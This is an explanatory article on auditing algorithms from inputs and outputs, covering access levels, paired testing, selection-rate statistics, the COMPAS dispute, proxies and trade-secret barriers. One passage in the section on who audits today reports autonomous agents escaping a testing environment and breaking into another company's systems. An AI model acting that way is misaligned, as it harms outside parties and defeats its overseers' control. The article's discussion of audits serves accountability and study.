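# Auditing algorithms from inputs and outputs versus relying on model-generated explanations

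## What ways are there to find out how an algorithm treats people?

An algorithm audit is an outside assessment of how an automated system treats the people it affects. Companies and public bodies use such systems to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, which advertisements a person sees and what appears at the top of search results. Few of the people affected can inspect them. Since about 2010, researchers, journalists and regulators have developed methods for studying these systems from outside, borrowing much of their approach from older research on discrimination in housing and hiring.

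In an invented case, a woman applies to an online lender for a loan. The lender scores each application with a model, a program that has learned from past loans to predict who will repay. Her score is low and the lender turns her down, writing that her credit history is too short. She suspects that her postcode counted against her, and that people of her ethnic group, many of whom live nearby, generally fare worse with this lender.

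Three sorts of evidence could help her. She, or someone acting for her, could study the lender's decisions to see how often it refuses people from different districts, or what happens when two applications differ only in the postcode. They could ask for the code and the model and try to work out what the system does with a postcode. Or they could accept the reason in the letter. The letter is the easiest to get, but it comes from the party under suspicion. The code and the model are on the lender's servers. Outsiders can in principle observe the pattern of decisions, but someone has to collect or generate many decisions to reveal it.

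The lender here is the provider, the company or public body that builds or runs the system. The auditor is the third party that investigates it, such as a researcher, journalist, regulator or hired firm. In an input-output audit, the auditor examines only what goes into the system and what comes out, without seeing how it works.

### Code, training data and weights

The lender's "algorithm" includes at least its source code, training data and weights. The source code is the instructions that the lender's engineers wrote. One part of it reads an application, turns it into numbers, passes them to the model and compares the resulting score with a cut-off. Another part trains the model. The training data are the records of earlier borrowers, showing what each one put on the form and whether they repaid. The weights are the numbers that the training program calculated from those records, and they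 determine how much each item on the form counts.

The simplest model of this kind computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or years of credit history, and each w is the weight on that fact. The source code contains the instruction to multiply and add. It does not contain the values of w. To find those, the training program starts from arbitrary weights, scores the past borrowers, measures how far the scores fall from what really happened, and nudges the weights to shrink the error, over and over. If borrowers from one district defaulted more often in the records, the weight on that district may well end up negative, although no engineer ever wrote a rule about it. The same code trained on another lender's records would produce a different rule. So the rule that a learned model applies lies mostly in its weights, and someone who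 reads only the code will miss it. Large neural networks have billions of weights, and a person can seldom read a meaning off any one of them.

Engineers still write some of an algorithm's rules by hand. They choose which facts go in, set the cut-off, and can add overrides. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) cites searches by the researcher Benjamin Edelman that turned up what looked like hard-coded rules placing Google's own services first for certain queries. But Sandvig and colleagues did not expect a disclosed algorithm to contain a line that checks an applicant's race and then discriminates, and they point out that some harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm runs on a particular set of data. Their example is Reddit, the discussion site, which published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what one part of it did,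 and people trying to settle the matter ended up feeding data into the code and watching what came out.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on what access the provider gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the vocabulary that much of the field now uses. With black-box access, an auditor can only design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. In the lender's case, the auditor would submit made-up applications and read the decisions.

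Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. An auditor of a language model might see the probability it gave each possible next word, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. White-box access is full access to the model. The auditor can examine its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly) and can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

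Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built the system and how they use it. This includes source code, training data, documentation, design decisions, deployment details and the results of the provider's own tests. It is separate from access to the model itself, and an auditor can have plenty of one with none of the other. Some AI developers, for instance, let anyone download a model's weights but keep the training data private. Conversely, if a court ordered our lender to disclose its source code, that alone would not give the court the model.

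An input-output audit does not always need black-box access. A journalist who cannot submit anything to the lender's system can still use a spreadsheet of its past decisions to compare refusal rates between districts. People disagree about whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the answer depends on what the auditor is trying to detect.

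### Explanations, faithful and merely plausible

The reason in the refusal letter is a provider-supplied explanation, an account of a decision that comes from the provider or from a tool it runs. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools of this sort, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output.

Language models have added another source of reasons. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and recommends a decision. If a loan officer asks why it recommended refusal, the model will write a fluent paragraph, called a self-explanation. Many language models also write a passage of reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought. The model works from this text when it generates its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike a self-explanation written afterwards. But a chain of thought may not mention everything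 that shaped the answer.

An auditor needs to establish whether any of these explanations is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, or merely plausible. In the case of the refused applicant, suppose that an auditor gets black-box access to the original scoring model and can see the scores. The auditor resubmits her application with fifteen years of credit history instead of two, and the score does not change. The auditor then restores the two years and changes only the postcode, and the score rises past the cut-off. The lender's explanation was plausible, because her credit history was short and lenders often care about that, but it was a false account of this decision.

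A reader can judge how plausible an explanation is from the text alone, but judging whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the system's behaviour or workings. Casper and colleagues quote a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that includes much the same requirement under the name "explanation accuracy".

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The auditor's method with the postcode is a paired test, in which someone submits two inputs that differ in one attribute and compares the outputs. Paired testing is older than automated lending. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how civic organisations in the United States worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document how people of different races fared. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so these groups had to rely on persuasion, for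 which they needed facts.

Fair housing groups later used paired tests to check individual complaints. According to the economist Yinger's *Closed Doors, Opportunities Lost*, when a black or Hispanic person reported that an agent had unfairly denied them a flat, the group sent a comparable white person to ask about the same flat. If the agent offered it, the group had evidence it could take to court. Researchers saw that they could measure how common discrimination was by running the same tests on a sample of agents. They ran small studies in Southern California in 1955 and 1971, and larger ones in Britain in 1967 and Detroit in 1974–75. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas, which produced evidence of significant discrimination against black people in both sales and rentals.

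It is hard to make the two testers alike in everything except the attribute under study. For a second national study in 1989, with about 3,800 tests, the researchers matched partners on sex, age and general appearance, and assigned them similar incomes, occupations and families for the visit. They gave the minority partner a slightly higher income so that income could not explain worse treatment. Both partners had the same training, visited the agent a short time apart in random order, and filled in their reports separately.

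Many social scientists moved from visits to letters, partly because two live people still differ in ways that no researcher can control. In the best-known study of hiring, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, varying the name at the top. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back than those with black-sounding names, according to *AI Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientists Head and Metaxa. But letters can test only the first step of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Together, those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback.

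A computer system had already come under similar scrutiny by then. American Airlines launched its reservation system, SABRE, in 1960, and travel agents across the country came to book most airlines' flights through it. Sandvig and colleagues write that American's staff noticed agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, and that a group inside the company began choosing sorting criteria that favored American's own flights. Rival airlines compiled records of the search results, which Danaé Metaxa, in an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), counts among the earliest known audits of this kind. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the practice and testified that preferential display was the whole competitive reason for building the system. In 1984, after this evidence from outputs had emerged, the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation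 systems to disclose, to anyone who asked, the criteria they used to order flights and the weight given to each.

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues used SABRE as the starting point for a proposal to adapt the audit study to online platforms. They outlined five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what they searched for and what they saw. A scraping audit sends repeated automated queries to a site. A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users with chosen characteristics, and a crowdsourced audit replaces those programs with paid or volunteer humans. The team thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising, partly because it was less likely to break laws against unauthorised computer access. All the designs except the code audit work from inputs and outputs.

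A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among thousands of landlords, none of whom matters much individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually concerns one named company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected algorithm audits to resemble investigative reporting and to meet organised corporate resistance. According to Head and Metaxa's summary, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had already reported in 2013 that advertisements on Google were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the searched name was black-sounding.

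In social science, an "audit" is a field experiment on discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues found that people had come to use the word for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that only observe outcomes and studies that inspect the algorithm directly. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system "passed an audit" unless they know what the auditor did.

The Berkman Klein Center's page for *Auditing AI*, an open-access book from MIT Press, lists Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who both co-wrote the 2014 proposal, among its eleven authors. Metaxa, another of the eleven, defines an AI audit in the Penn Engineering interview as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals, and contrasts it with a tax audit, where the law obliges the other side to produce its records. Metaxa's own group recently tested chatbots without needing anything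 from the companies, by asking the chatbots thousands of questions about abortion law and checking the replies against the law of each US state. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota, and was much lower in states with more restrictions.

### Who audits today, and for whom

Head and Metaxa list regulators, law firms, civil society groups, journalists, academics and consultancies among those who now carry out audits. They answer to different people. Academics and journalists mostly choose their own targets, work without the provider's cooperation and publish for the public. Regulators gather evidence to enforce rules. Law firms and consultancies work for a client, who may be the company whose system they are assessing. Ordinary users also do some of this work when they notice odd behaviour in a product and discuss it publicly.

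Demand for audits also comes from people who have to deal with a system they did not build. Metaxa recalls a lawyer from a human rights organisation negotiating a settlement with a social media platform over content filters that allegedly discriminated against some groups of users. The platform said it could not reduce the bias or track improvement over time. Metaxa could tell the lawyer that both were possible, and which evaluations to ask for.

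Most third-party assessments of the developers of the most advanced AI models rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Private assessors who see non-public material usually do so under individual contracts whose terms seldom become public, and the developer can have a large say in the timing, the scope and what is published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much deeper access, but they also warn of what happened at Enron and Wirecard, where the financial auditors depended heavily on a few large clients for their income.

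A recent investigation at OpenAI illustrates the terms outsiders may have to accept. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external inquiry, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

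*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews published work on audits of whole AI systems. Most of the audits it covers lacked an external, independent auditor, and over 66% were concepts or proposals.

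## How can unfair treatment be measured from inputs and outputs alone?

Auditors who see only inputs and outputs work in one of two ways. They compare how groups fared in decisions the system has already made about real people, or they make up inputs and change one thing at a time. A system can look fair under one method and unfair under the other, because the first measures differences in outcomes between groups, while the second measures the effect of changing a single input.

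### What each design shows about cause

Suppose a journalist gets 200 decisions by the lender in the invented case, 100 from a northern district and 100 from a southern one. The lender approved 58 of the northern applicants and 82 of the southern ones, but it may still have ignored the district altogether. Suppose 80 of the northern applicants and 20 of the southern ones had low incomes, and the lender approved half of all low-income applicants and 90% of the rest. It would then approve 40 + 18 = 58 people in the north and 10 + 72 = 82 in the south, which matches the journalist's figures, so income would account for the whole gap.

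Analysts try to compare similar applicants, either by looking within income bands or by fitting a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. But they can adjust only for what the records contain, and they have to decide whether adjusting is appropriate. If the lender's form leaves out the kinds of income that northerners tend to have, the gap in recorded income is part of the unfairness, and adjusting for it would hide that unfairness.

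Records of inputs and outputs are stronger evidence of a disparity than of its cause. In US employment law, a disparity can matter by itself. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more, whatever the employer intended. The same statistics can be used in both kinds of case, because a large gap that the employer cannot explain is circumstantial evidence of intent.

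Records can also suggest which inputs affect a system's scores, even if the auditor cannot query it. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained a simple, readable model to reproduce a secret system's scores, and a second model of the same type to predict what later happened to the people scored. If the two models treat an input differently, the secret system may be giving it more or less weight than the outcomes justify. The team first tried this on systems whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for police stops, which gives three points for a suspicious object and one point each for two other signs. From 126,457 scored stops, their model recovered these point values and gave no weight to anything else. For a Chicago police risk score, the data contained sixteen inputs, and the model picked out the same eight that the police said they used.

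A paired test gives much stronger evidence about cause, because the auditor changes only the attribute being tested. It is also easier to run on software than on people. Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that to test a human hiring process this way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved, give them stacks of applications and hope they behaved normally while being watched. An auditor can query a program thousands of times, and researchers now automate such tests for language models.

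A paired test measures the effect of one attribute on the inputs that the auditor tried. If the auditor changes the applicant's name but not the postcode, a lender that penalizes the postcode will pass, and people from that district will still be refused. The test also cannot reveal why the system behaves as it does. Cen and Alur list the developers' intentions among the blind spots of black-box auditing.

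### How outsiders collect the data

The simplest way to collect data is scraping, in which a program repeatedly requests pages from a website and records what it returns. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of a journalist at *The Atlantic* who requested Netflix pages one after another and found that the company sorted its films into 76,897 narrow genres. Scraping suits information that is already public. It involves no random assignment, so establishing cause is as hard as with any other set of records, and it works only as long as the platform allows it. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), studies of YouTube's recommendations multiplied largely because the site's programming interface once made them possible, but it no longer does.

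For systems that respond to a user's history, auditors often create test accounts, or sock puppets. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok advertises to minors, explains that auditors usually settle the question first, then design user profiles and sequences of actions that imitate realistic behaviour. A new account has no history, so earlier activity can't explain what the platform recommends. However, TikTok's feed adapts quickly, and two accounts that start out alike may end up with different feeds by chance. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) addresses this by building up one account's history and copying it to others, so that different feed controls can be tested from the same starting point.

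Volunteers have real histories, but they also have tastes that an auditor cannot fully observe or control. If women see fewer advertisements for engineering jobs, the platform may have chosen to show them fewer, or it may be responding to what those women clicked on earlier. Sandvig and colleagues also pointed out that the sample must contain enough people from each group that might be treated badly, which is expensive to arrange, and that people misreport what they did online. Saved pages and browser plug-ins that record what appears on the screen remove much of the misreporting problem.

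In direct querying, the auditor submits what an ordinary customer would submit, such as a loan application, a question to a chatbot or an advertisement. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a report from October 2026, describes an audit that used advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to run them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook showed them selectively to men or women. A lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation that pursued the matter, said that a decision by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had confirmed the discrimination. Because the advertisements were neutral, their wording could not account for the skew. However, an auditor cannot tell from this design alone whether the skew came from Facebook's predictions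 about men and women in general or from the past clicks of the particular people online that day.

### An audit from donated records: Uber's pay

A provider's own records are usually better than anything an outsider can observe, and sometimes the people in those records can obtain them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of their data. Through it, 258 Uber drivers in the UK donated records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data typically arrived as 40 to 45 disorganised files, which the team had to clean, join and interpret with help from drivers and organisers.

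Uber introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in early 2023. Before that, it took a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. Afterwards, the passenger's price and the driver's fee moved independently, and the app did not show drivers what the passenger had paid. Uber's spokesman said the company's share had been stable for years, but in the donated records its median share rose in the year after the change and reached 50% on some trips. Passengers paid more. A few drivers earned more per hour, but most earned less and spent more of their time waiting for jobs.

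No single driver could have found this from their own account. The team also had to choose how to define an hour of work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, while an employment tribunal's definition, which the UK Supreme Court upheld, includes time a driver spends logged in and available. Hourly pay fell in the year after the change even under Uber's definition.

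The comparison is between two periods, so other changes in 2023, such as in the number of drivers on the road, could have contributed to the differences. The drivers also volunteered through an organisation that campaigns on their behalf, and may not be typical. These doubts apply more to the fall in hourly pay than to Uber's share of individual fares, which comes directly from the company's figures.

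### Comparing selection rates

Once an auditor has decisions for two groups, the usual first step is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose an employer's screening program passes 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B. The rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio is

0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

US agencies adopted a threshold for this number in 1978. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The screening program's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. The rule is simple enough for software to enforce, and pymetrics, a company that sold hiring tests, let researchers examine its code partly to check that the code enforced it.

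*The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* calls the threshold an arbitrary rule of thumb. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares acceptances or rejections. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.97, which easily passes, yet the employer rejects the second group at two and a half times the rate of the first. The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size, so the EEOC's text makes exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. But the rule does not specify which statistical test to use.

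A common choice is the two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups had the same chance of selection and measures how surprising the observed gap would then be:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the example, p is 780/1,400, or about 0.557. The denominator is 0.0294, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between groups of this size. The observed gap is −0.15, so z is about −5.1. Auditors conventionally treat a z beyond about 2 in either direction as statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three million.

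With a tenth of the applicants and the same rates (60 of 100 and 18 of 40), the impact ratio is still 0.75, but z is only −1.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. By contrast, if a program passes 6,000 of 10,000 people in one group and 5,700 of 10,000 in another, the ratio is 0.95, above the four-fifths threshold, but z is −4.3. This smaller gap is almost certainly real, though whether three percentage points matter is a separate judgement. An auditor should therefore report both the size of the gap and how certain it is.

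With the smaller sample, the result also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the employer complies with the law, 60 of 100 against 18 of 40 is too little evidence to show otherwise, and the employer is cleared. But the same data are consistent with anything from a 3-point gap in favour of group B to a 33-point gap against it. If the employer were presumed non-compliant and had to show that the gap was under, say, 5 points, it would fail. Cen and Alur add that a provider has little reason to hand over data if it is presumed compliant, and good reason to do so if it is presumed non-compliant.

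The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing. In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, probably including the passages on identifying adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Liability for disparate impact comes from the Civil Rights Act itself, so people could still sue. Some software vendors also commission bias audits that rely on the four-fifths rule.

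### Counting flips in paired tests

The z-test treats the two groups as separate sets of people. In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice and can therefore detect much smaller effects. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications to a screening program, each once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B. Most pairs get the same decision under both names, so they give no evidence of which name the program favours. In 60 pairs the program passes only the version with the group A name, and in 30 only the version with the group B name.

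If neither name had an advantage, each of those 90 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With b flips in one direction and c in the other,

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more less than twice in a thousand tries. The effect is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and compared, for instance, 500 passes out of 1,000 with 470 out of 1,000, the z-test would have given about 1.3, which is not significant.

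McNemar's test measures only whether decisions flip more often in one direction than the other. If 45 pairs had flipped each way, the statistic and the average effect would both be zero, even though 90 decisions would have changed with the name. An auditor who cares about individuals should therefore also report the total number of flips. Some flips may be noise, especially with language models, which can give different answers to identical inputs. To estimate this noise, a careful auditor also submits some applications twice unchanged and counts how often the decision flips.

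The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor who makes 1,000 pairs by putting 100 pairs of names on ten résumés has tested only ten résumés, so the formula will overstate the certainty of the result. Auditors usually address this by varying the applications more widely. An auditor who tests twenty attributes at the 5% level should also expect about one "significant" finding even if the system ignores all of them. The usual remedy is to name the main comparison in advance or require stronger evidence for each one.

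### Failures too rare to show up

Sometimes an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about housing law, drawn at random from those that tenants really ask, and it never gives an answer that would lead a tenant to break the law. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

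r = 3/n

If a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 1,000 trials, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3 in 1,000. If the chatbot answers a million such questions a month, up to 3,000 of its answers could still be harmful. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the auditor would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If all 1,000 questions had been in English, the result would not apply to the chatbot's answers in Spanish. Auditors who worry about rare failures therefore often write difficult questions or start from complaints instead of sampling at random. This finds failures faster, but auditors can no longer use the results to estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

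### COMPAS and the choice of a fairness standard

The best-known dispute over an input-output audit followed the newsroom ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS later became known to lawyers through *State v. Loomis*, a case about its secrecy. ProPublica used scores from Broward County, Florida. As Tan and colleagues note, it obtained the data from the county through a public records request, not from the company that made COMPAS. The journalists checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were, it had given low scores to 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people, and the dispute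 that followed was not about the data or the arithmetic.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, and COMPAS did reasonably well by that standard. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures were correct. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool cannot in general meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the Broward data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. In an invented example of this conflict, a tool sorts 100 people from each of two groups into "high risk" and "low risk". In both groups, 60% of those it calls high risk reoffend and 20% of those it calls low risk do. The labels are therefore equally well calibrated,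 meaning that each label corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, out of 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Called high risk | 75 (45 reoffend) | 25 (15 reoffend) |
| Called low risk | 25 (5 reoffend) | 75 (15 reoffend) |
| Non-reoffenders called high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders called low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

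Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a non-reoffender in group B. Suppose the maker adjusts the tool so that, in both groups, it wrongly labels 20% of non-reoffenders high risk and misses 20% of reoffenders. In group A, it labels 40 reoffenders and 10 others high risk, so the label is right 80% of the time. In group B, it labels 24 reoffenders and 14 others high risk, so the label is right only 63% of the time. With equal error rates, a judge can no longer interpret the label the same way for both groups.

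The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the conflict in one equation:

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Here b is the share of the group who reoffend (its base rate), v is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If two groups have the same v and m but different b, their false positive rates must also differ, except in trivial cases such as a tool that never gives a wrong high-risk label. A better algorithm can shrink the gap, but more testing cannot remove the conflict.

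Another standard is statistical parity, which Cen and Alur define as selection rates that differ by no more than a set tolerance. It is similar to the four-fifths rule, and the invented tool fails it by a wide margin. Individual fairness requires the system to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to judge who counts as similar. An auditor has to choose among these standards, and the data cannot settle the choice. If the main harm is that harmless people go to jail, the false positive rate seems the natural measure. If officials will use the score as a probability, calibration matters more. An auditor who chooses only after seeing the results can nearly always find a standard that the system fails, and a provider can nearly always find one that it passes.

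The Broward data had weaknesses that affected both sides. New arrests reflect policing as well as crime, and Tan and colleagues warn that historical discrimination against African Americans may have biased the recorded outcomes. When they applied their own method to ProPublica's data, COMPAS appeared to place African Americans at higher risk, and white people at lower risk, than those outcomes warranted, but they could not say why. They had also devised a check for missing information. If the model that imitates the scores and the model that predicts the outcomes make errors on the same people, the data probably lack something that the secret system used. By this check, ProPublica's data were probably missing at least one key input to COMPAS.

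### When nobody recorded race or sex

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor must know who belongs to which group, and many records lack this information. In the United States, employers have long had to keep such data on applicants. The EEOC's guidelines even let federal agencies infer adverse impact if an employer has too few people from some group and has failed to keep the records. These duties are now in doubt because a separate EEOC proposal would end the record-keeping part of the guidelines. In November 2026, the agency also sent the White House a final rule to abolish the yearly reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). Some states will still require their own reports.

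Auditors can ask people their race, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. More often, auditors estimate it. A method widely used in lending does this from a person's surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and that a black person in the country is four times as likely as a white person to live in a given district. Someone with that surname in that district then has a 4 in 5 chance of being black. The auditor can count them as 0.8 of a black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

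This method works tolerably for large numbers of people but badly for individuals, and its errors are not random. The lender's model is suspected of marking down applicants from a particular postcode. The method will misclassify many white residents of that postcode as black, and many black people who live elsewhere as white. The estimated gap between the groups may then be larger or smaller than the true one, depending on how the lender treats each misclassified group. A sensible auditor tests the method on a smaller set of people whose group is known and reports how much the result changes.

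Paired tests avoid the difficulty, since the auditor assigns the attribute. But names are an imperfect signal too, because a first name can suggest age or social class as well as race. Auditors therefore use many names for each group and check that people associate each name with the intended group.

### Proxies

Removing race or sex from a system's inputs does not prevent it from treating groups differently, because other inputs can carry much of the same information. Auditors call these inputs proxies, and the postcode in the lender's case is one. We Demain's *IA et recrutement* gives a less obvious example from online work platforms, which rank freelancers partly by how many jobs they have completed. Women on these platforms have completed fewer jobs on average than men of similar age, education, hourly rate and ratings. They therefore rank lower and fewer clients see them, so the gap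 in experience grows even though the system holds no demographic data.

A current lawsuit depends on the same idea. Twenty-six current and former employees sued Meta in July 2026, alleging that it chose whom to lay off using AI systems that drew on keystrokes and other measures of activity. Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List* (2026) explains that the complaint alleges that people on medical or family leave could not accumulate the activity the systems rewarded, not that Meta fed medical information to an algorithm. Meta denies the allegations and says that people made the decisions.

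Comparing real outcomes between groups will catch a proxy that a paired test of names alone misses, because the gap appears regardless of which input caused it. To find that input, an auditor can check how well each input predicts group membership, then run paired tests on the ones that predict it best, for example by changing only the postcode or only the number of completed jobs. If the output changes, the auditor has found an input through which the system disadvantages the group. The disadvantage may still be lawful. Under US law, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business, though the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

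### Unrealistic test inputs

The more freely an auditor invents inputs, the less they may resemble what the system normally receives. Changing one attribute can produce an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with fifteen years of credit history. A model may respond erratically to such a case because its training data contained nothing like it, and the auditor then learns little about how the model treats real applicants. Auditors reduce this risk by starting from real applications, with personal details removed, and by changing related facts together when necessary.

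Test accounts have a similar weakness, because most follow a fixed script, watching certain videos to the end and skipping others. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes the resulting behaviour as "flat". A recommendation system learns from what the user does, and the user reacts to what it recommends, so a script that never reacts leaves out half of the process. The paper proposes having AI agents run the accounts on the live platform. An agent can take on a persona and respond to what it sees, and adding agents costs less than adding human volunteers. However, the underlying language model's own tendencies also affect the agent's behaviour. Auditors could check for this by comparing the agents' feeds with feeds donated by real users of the same age and interests.

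## Why can outsiders seldom see the source code?

Auditors work from outputs mostly because they have no choice. A company such as the lender in the invented case can ignore a request for its code, because in most countries neither its customers nor the public has a general right to read it. Legal questions arise when someone tries to get around that refusal, for instance by asking a judge to order disclosure, testing the lender's website with fake accounts, or reverse-engineering a copy of the software.

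### Trade secrets

In the United States, a company's code is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it, and if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as using passwords and confidentiality agreements. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains this test, and an EU directive of the same year has a very similar one. A model's weights and training data can qualify too. The owner doesn't have to register anything, the protection has no end date, and nobody checks the claim until there is a dispute.

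Trade secret law forbids obtaining a secret improperly, for example by theft or bribery, or passing it on in breach of a promise. It therefore mainly restrains employees, contractors and business customers who have signed confidentiality agreements. It does not forbid working out what a product does by testing it, so an ordinary input-output audit does not infringe a trade secret. US law also protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking by revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

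None of this lets a company defy a court, so companies that want to keep code out of a trial rely on a separate rule of evidence, the trade-secret privilege. In its usual form, the privilege lets the owner withhold a secret unless doing so would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Judges decide what counts as injustice, and in criminal cases they have often sided with the company.

The best-known case about a secret algorithm, *State v. Loomis*, was decided on constitutional grounds. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police in a car that had been used in a shooting. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the judge relied partly on a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. Loomis got six years in prison. He could not find out how COMPAS weighed its inputs, according to CDT's *Trade Secrets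 and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017). The appeals court asked the state's supreme court whether this secrecy violated due process by preventing defendants from challenging the tool's scientific validity.

All seven justices allowed courts to keep using COMPAS, with conditions. A judge may consider the score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the report must warn the judge that the maker keeps the weighting secret. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind his score, which came from his own answers and from public records. A defendant who can see these inputs (the x's in the lender's formula) but not the weights (the w's) could catch a miscounted arrest, but could not tell whether the tool gives too much weight to age.

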